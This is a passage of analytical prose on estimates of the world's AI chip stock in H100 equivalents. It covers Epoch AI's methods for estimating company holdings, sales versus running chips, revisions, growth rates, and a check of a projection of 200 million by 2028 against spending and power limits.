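Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta. These companies presumably buy few gaming products, so Epoch AI converts their shares of total revenue into shares of data centre revenue, which was about 88% of the total.

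Capital spending can be used to test those shares. The next table applies Epoch AI's 2025 shares to Nvidia's $194 billion of data centre revenue. The resulting spending figures are slightly high because Epoch AI lowered all five shares for the quarter to January 2026, when Nvidia said its five largest customers of this kind accounted for only a little over half of data centre revenue.

| Company | 2025 capex | Share of Nvidia's data centre revenue | Implied spending | Part of capex |
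|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $110 billion | 21% | $41 billion | 37% |
| Meta | $72 billion | 13% | $25 billion | 35% |
| Oracle | $35 billion | 7–8% | $14–16 billion | 39–44% |
| Google | $90 billion | 9% | $17 billion | 19% |
| Amazon | $132 billion | 9% | $17 billion | 13% |

Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share from 11% to about 13%. At 11%, the portion of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, which Epoch AI thought unlikely while Meta was spending heavily on AI. Oracle had less analyst coverage, so Epoch AI used the ratio of its capex to Microsoft's and Meta's, which suggested a share of about 6%. It raised this to 7–8% because Oracle spends little of its capex on buildings.

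The test is much less informative for Google and Amazon, which also buy large numbers of their own chips. A wide range of Nvidia purchases would fit within Google's $90 billion of infrastructure spending. Epoch AI relies on press reports instead, including one that each company had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks.

Capex can also help identify errors in reported chip purchases. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. That is $100,000 per GPU, but a complete rack typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU. The $40 billion also exceeds Oracle's entire capex for the year. It may have included later phases or other equipment.

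The last step converts shares of revenue into shares of chips. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less than smaller cloud companies. If hyperscalers make up half the market and pay 10% less, they pay 90% of the full price while the market average is 95%, so they get 95 ÷ 90 ≈ 1.06 times as many chips per dollar as the average. Epoch AI therefore raises hyperscalers' chip counts by 3 to 6%.

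This method is much more detailed than the one Epoch AI used for the period to mid-2024, which counted every Nvidia chip sold since the start of 2023 as an H100. The earlier method gave about 3 million H100e, whereas Epoch AI's January 2026 table gives about 2.6 million for the same period. But the later method adjusts the shares to fit the capex figures, so agreement with capex is not independent evidence that the shares are correct.

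#### Holdings at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, almost 4 million of which come from TPUs. The figures below for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle are rougher. They come from splitting the five companies' combined 60% of Nvidia's computing power according to revenue share, then adding each company's Trainium or AMD chips.

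| Owner | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | about 3.1 million | 16% |
| Meta | about 2.2 million | 11% |
| Amazon | about 2.2 million | 11% |
| Oracle | about 1.0 million | 5% |
| Chinese customers, without smuggled chips | 1.2 million | 6% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 4 million | 20% |

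The first five rows add up to 68%, slightly less than the 71% that Epoch AI calculates, so at least one of the rough figures is a little low. The five companies' share was 63% in early 2024.

Epoch AI's estimate of CoreWeave's GPU count is among the most reliable because it is based on the company's published electrical capacity, which was 850 megawatts at the end of 2025, rather than on a share of Nvidia's revenue. At typical rental prices, those GPUs would have earned about $4.9 billion during the year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

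Google leads in computing power because its chips cost less. Microsoft spent more on capex in 2025, but Google bought most of its computing power at about a third of Nvidia's price.

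## From quarterly sales to a world total and a growth rate

Every ownership share depends on a world total, the stock of all computing power sold up to a given date. Estimators build this total by adding up quarterly sales, which are flows. The rows of Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table add up as follows.

| Period | Sold during the period | Total sold by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 million H100e | 0.28 million H100e |
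| 2023 | 1.29 million | 1.57 million |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 6.8 million |
| January to September 2025 | 9.7 million | 16.5 million |

The table leaves out chips sold before 2022, so the stock starts from zero. This has little effect on the recent total, since nearly 60% of the computing power in the last row was less than nine months old. Growth rates are affected more, because starting from zero makes the stock grow very fast at first.

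### Sold chips and running chips

A count of sales becomes a count of working machines after two adjustments:

running stock = chips sold up to one installation delay ago − chips since retired

Epoch AI considered delays of one and two quarters for the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Readers can use the quarterly data to calculate the effect of other delays.

| Assumption | Running at the end of 2025 |
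|---|---|
| Half a quarter's delay | about 18 million H100e |
| One quarter | about 16 million |
| Two quarters | about 12 million |
| Three quarters | about 9 million |
| One quarter, and chips last four years | about 16 million |
| One quarter, and chips last two years | about 15 million |

The delay has such a large effect because sales were growing quickly. If a stock triples every year, it was 76% of its current size one quarter ago and 58% two quarters ago. If it grows 2.5-fold a year instead, a one-quarter delay lowers the total by about 20% rather than 24%.

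Assuming that chips last four years does not change the total at the end of 2025, because chips older than that were sold before 2022 and were never counted. Even a two-year life removes only about 1 million H100e. If the stock grows by a constant factor g each year, the share older than L years is 1 ÷ g^L. For a four-year life, that is about 1% at threefold growth and 3% at 2.5-fold growth. If growth fell to 1.3-fold a year and stayed there, the share would be 35%, so estimators can ignore retirement only while growth remains fast.

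Owners also have little reason to switch off old chips at the moment. In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel argued that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% during the year.

### The published totals

Published totals have grown from about 3 million H100e to more than 30 million in two years, but they don't all cover the same chips.

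| Published | Total | Date it describes | Makers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | about 3 million H100e, plus about 650,000 for TPUs | mid-2024 (TPUs: September) | Nvidia, Google |
| 8 January 2026 | over 15 million | autumn 2025 | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei |
| 2026, Stanford's AI Index | 17.1 million | probably late 2025 | probably the same five |
| 20 May 2026 | about 20 million | end of 2025 | the main designers |
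| November 2026, inferred from growth | about 32 million | mid-2026 | the main designers |

For its 2024 estimate, Epoch AI divided Nvidia's chip revenue over ten quarters by the price of an A100 for 2022 and of an H100 afterwards. For Google, it took a SemiAnalysis report that TPU data centres drew more than a gigawatt and converted that power into H100 equivalents based on energy efficiency. The January 2026 table, built from Broadcom's revenue, gives almost the same figure for TPUs, 652,000 H100e by September 2024. The match is partly luck, because the table leaves out TPUs from before late 2022.

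The Decoder reported the 15 million figure in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), when the dataset was released. The last row is based on Li's finding that the stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Multiplying the roughly 12 million H100e sold by June 2025 by 2.6 gives about 32 million.

#### Coverage

Part of the rise since 2024 comes from counting more companies. The 2024 estimate left out AMD, Huawei and Amazon, which make up 3.0 million of the 16.5 million H100e in the January table. The estimated stock rose 5.5-fold in 15 months, from 3 million to 16.5 million, but the table's figures for Nvidia and Google alone rose 4.4-fold, from 3.1 million to 13.5 million.

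The 2024 estimate also compared chips at 16 bits instead of 8, which hardly affected the result for the chips of that time. The later addition of Cambricon raised the total by only about 0.2%.

#### Revisions

Other changes came from better information about the same chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its TPU estimates, which accounts for about 0.8 million of the 3.1 million H100e in the table's TPU rows. Two months later, the cut to the Trainium2 count removed 0.74 million H100e. The two corrections almost cancelled out in the world total, but they were large for Google and Amazon individually.

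The Trainium cut also explains why the rows add up to 16.5 million for September 2025, while Epoch AI later reported about 16 million. With the lower Trainium2 deliveries, the sum is 15.9 million. The 17.1 million in Stanford's report may have a similar origin. The January table includes a partial last quarter of 2025, so its total is 18.0 million, or 17.3 million after the Trainium cut.

Most of the increase from 15 million to 20 million was therefore real growth. Nvidia's sales and market share imply that about 4.5 million H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025. Revisions have been about 5% of the total, so the next one might change it by a similar amount. A mistake about the price of Nvidia's newest chips could change it by more.

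### One market, four growth rates

Epoch AI has published four growth rates that seem to contradict one another:

- 2.3-fold a year since 2019, for the stock of Nvidia chips (doubling every 10 months);
- 3.3-fold a year since 2022, for quarterly sales by all the main designers (7 months);
- about 6-fold in 2023, for quarterly sales (under 5 months);
- 2.5-fold a year since 2024, for quarterly sales (9 months).

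All four can come from a single series of sales. The numbers below are invented, in thousands of H100e.

| Year | Sold during the year | Total sold by year end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100 |
| 2 | 140 | 240 |
| 3 | 200 | 440 |
| 4 | 250 | 690 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 2,190 |
| 6 | 3,750 | 5,940 |
| 7 | 9,375 | 15,315 |

The total grew 153-fold between the end of year 1 and the end of year 7, or 2.3-fold a year. Annual sales grew 6-fold between years 4 and 5 and 2.5-fold a year after that, so from year 4 to year 7 they grew 37.5-fold, or 3.3-fold a year. This rate is high because the window starts just before the jump and includes only two ordinary years after it. The longer window gives a lower rate because it also includes the slow years.

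Quarterly sales jumped in 2023, when the H100 arrived just as demand surged after ChatGPT. They rose 5.9-fold, from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later. Nvidia's sales alone rose 5.8-fold, so the jump did not come from the data covering more companies. From the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, sales grew 2.5-fold a year, from 0.92 million to about 4.5 million H100e.

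The stock and sales can also grow at different rates in the same year. Epoch AI calculated that the stock tripled in 2025, while the computing power added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. Sales in the last quarter were 2.4 times those of a year before. When sales growth slows, the stock's growth slows later, because the stock still reflects the faster growth of earlier quarters. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

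#### How firm the fitted rates are

Epoch AI got the 3.3-fold rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales. The 90% interval, 2.7 to 4.1, reflects only how far the quarters scatter around that line, not errors in the sales estimates themselves. Some of those errors, such as prices that are 10% too high in every quarter, would make the total wrong without affecting the growth rate.

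The treatment of incomplete quarters matters more. The same kind of fit to the January table, from the start of 2022 to September 2025, gives growth of 3.9-fold a year. Adding the last quarter of 2025, which was less than half complete, lowers the rate to 3.4-fold. The published rate is close to 3.4-fold, so it may include that quarter.

Incomplete coverage of early sales raises the growth estimate. AMD, Huawei and Amazon enter the table only in the first quarter of 2024, so their earlier sales count as zero. Epoch AI judged the effect on growth to be minimal because these makers accounted for less than 10% of production at that point, but in its own data they account for 25% of the H100e sold that quarter. Fitting only Nvidia and Google gives growth of 3.5-fold a year instead of 3.9-fold, which lengthens the doubling time by about two weeks.

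Neither problem affects the 2.5-fold rate much, because that rate starts when coverage was already wide. It is the better figure for describing current growth.

#### Whether growth is still slowing

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* proposed the slower rate in October 2026. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth had slowed further since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. A pause between chip generations could also explain the apparent slowdown, since the data ended before Nvidia had booked any Rubin sales.

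Later figures allow a rough test. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year from 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, they would reach about 7 million in the second quarter of 2026 and 9 million in the third. The stock in mid-2026 would be about 33 million, close to the total inferred from Li's growth figure.

Nvidia's revenue for August to October 2026 suggests that it shipped 5.0 to 8.5 million H100e. Adding 2 million for TPUs and perhaps 0.7 million for all other makers gives a total of 7.7 to 11.2 million, compared with the nearly 10 million expected from the trend. This range is too wide to confirm the trend, but it shows no sign of a further slowdown.

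One maker's product cycle can noticeably change the world growth rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, attribute part of the recent growth to a doubling of TPU shipments in a single quarter. That doubling added 1 million H100e, more than half the increase in quarterly sales that the trend implies for the third quarter.

Spending gives a rougher check on the growth rate. Epoch AI notes that the large cloud companies' capital expenditure has been growing about 70% a year and that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these imply that the computing power bought grows 2.2-fold a year, a little below the measured rate. Epoch AI treats this as support for annual growth anywhere from 2-fold to 3-fold.

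#### Similar doubling times for other things

Two other published rates are easy to confuse with these because the numbers match. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Both rates describe the largest single installation, which can grow faster or slower than the world's stock, depending on how concentrated the chips become. The paper's dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity.

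### Would there be 200 million by the end of 2028?

In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in the *New York Times* that data centres held about 20 million AI chips. Citing Epoch AI, they wrote that the number was doubling roughly every nine months and was on pace to reach about 200 million by the end of 2028.

The 200 million figure is in H100e, although the article first calls them chips. It later calls the same total "H100 equivalents" and gives 2.4 million for March 2024. The January table lists 2.5 million H100e but 4.9 million packages by that date, so only the H100e count matches the article's figure. The H100e and package counts happened to match in late 2025, but they are now diverging. Package sales rose only from 1.7 million a quarter in early 2024 to 2.7 million in the third quarter of 2025. If they kept growing at that pace, the world would have about 80 million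 packages by the end of 2028.

The starting point of 20 million H100e is out of date because it was the total sold by the end of 2025. Four doublings from then to the end of 2028 would give 320 million. Starting from 20 million in August 2026 leaves time for only about three doublings, which gives roughly 170 million, near the published figure.

The projection does make sense as a count of running chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, makers will have sold about 215 million H100e by mid-2028. With a two-quarter delay between sale and use, those are the chips that would be running at the end of that year.

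If the 200 million figure counts chips sold, reaching it requires much less growth than the current trend. Makers should have sold about 53 million H100e by the end of 2026, including 33 million in that year.

| Growth in annual sales after 2026 | Sold in 2027 | Sold in 2028 | Total sold by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 million H100e | 33 million H100e | 119 million H100e |
| 1.67-fold a year | 55 million | 92 million | 200 million |
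| 2.5-fold a year | 83 million | 206 million | 342 million |

#### Money

Buyers will spend about $350 billion on AI chips in 2026, or $10,600 per H100e. If chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, the middle row implies chip spending of about $450 billion in 2027 and $580 billion in 2028, and the bottom row implies about $1.3 trillion in 2028.

Satariano and colleagues cite an IDC forecast that AI infrastructure spending will pass $1 trillion by 2029. Steady growth from IDC's $497 billion for 2026 would put spending near $790 billion in 2028. If chips made up 70% of that, chip spending would be about $550 billion, almost enough for the middle row. If IDC's forecast is right, close to 200 million H100e would be sold, and the nine-month doubling would have to end.

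#### Chips and power

The projection in the middle row requires 147 million H100e in two years. That would be about 17 million chips if all were Rubins, or 2.1 million a quarter. Nvidia sold an estimated 1.2 to 1.7 million Blackwells in its quarter to October 2026, so unit sales would have to rise, but not enormously. Most of the growth would come from each chip being worth more H100e. If chips were compared at 16 bits, the same 17 million Rubins would be worth only 67 million H100e, so whether the projection comes true depends partly on the number format used.

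The electricity condition is harder to meet. At Blackwell's 500 watts per H100e, and with 2.5 watts of data centre capacity for each watt of chip power, 200 million H100e would need 250 gigawatts. The same article gives SemiAnalysis's estimate that all the world's data centres used 64 gigawatts in 2025 and will use four times as much, or 256 gigawatts, by the end of 2030. The chips would need nearly all of that power two years earlier, unless newer generations use far less power per H100e. Rubin should help, since it does 3.5 times the 8-bit work of a B300, but older chips will still draw as much power as before.
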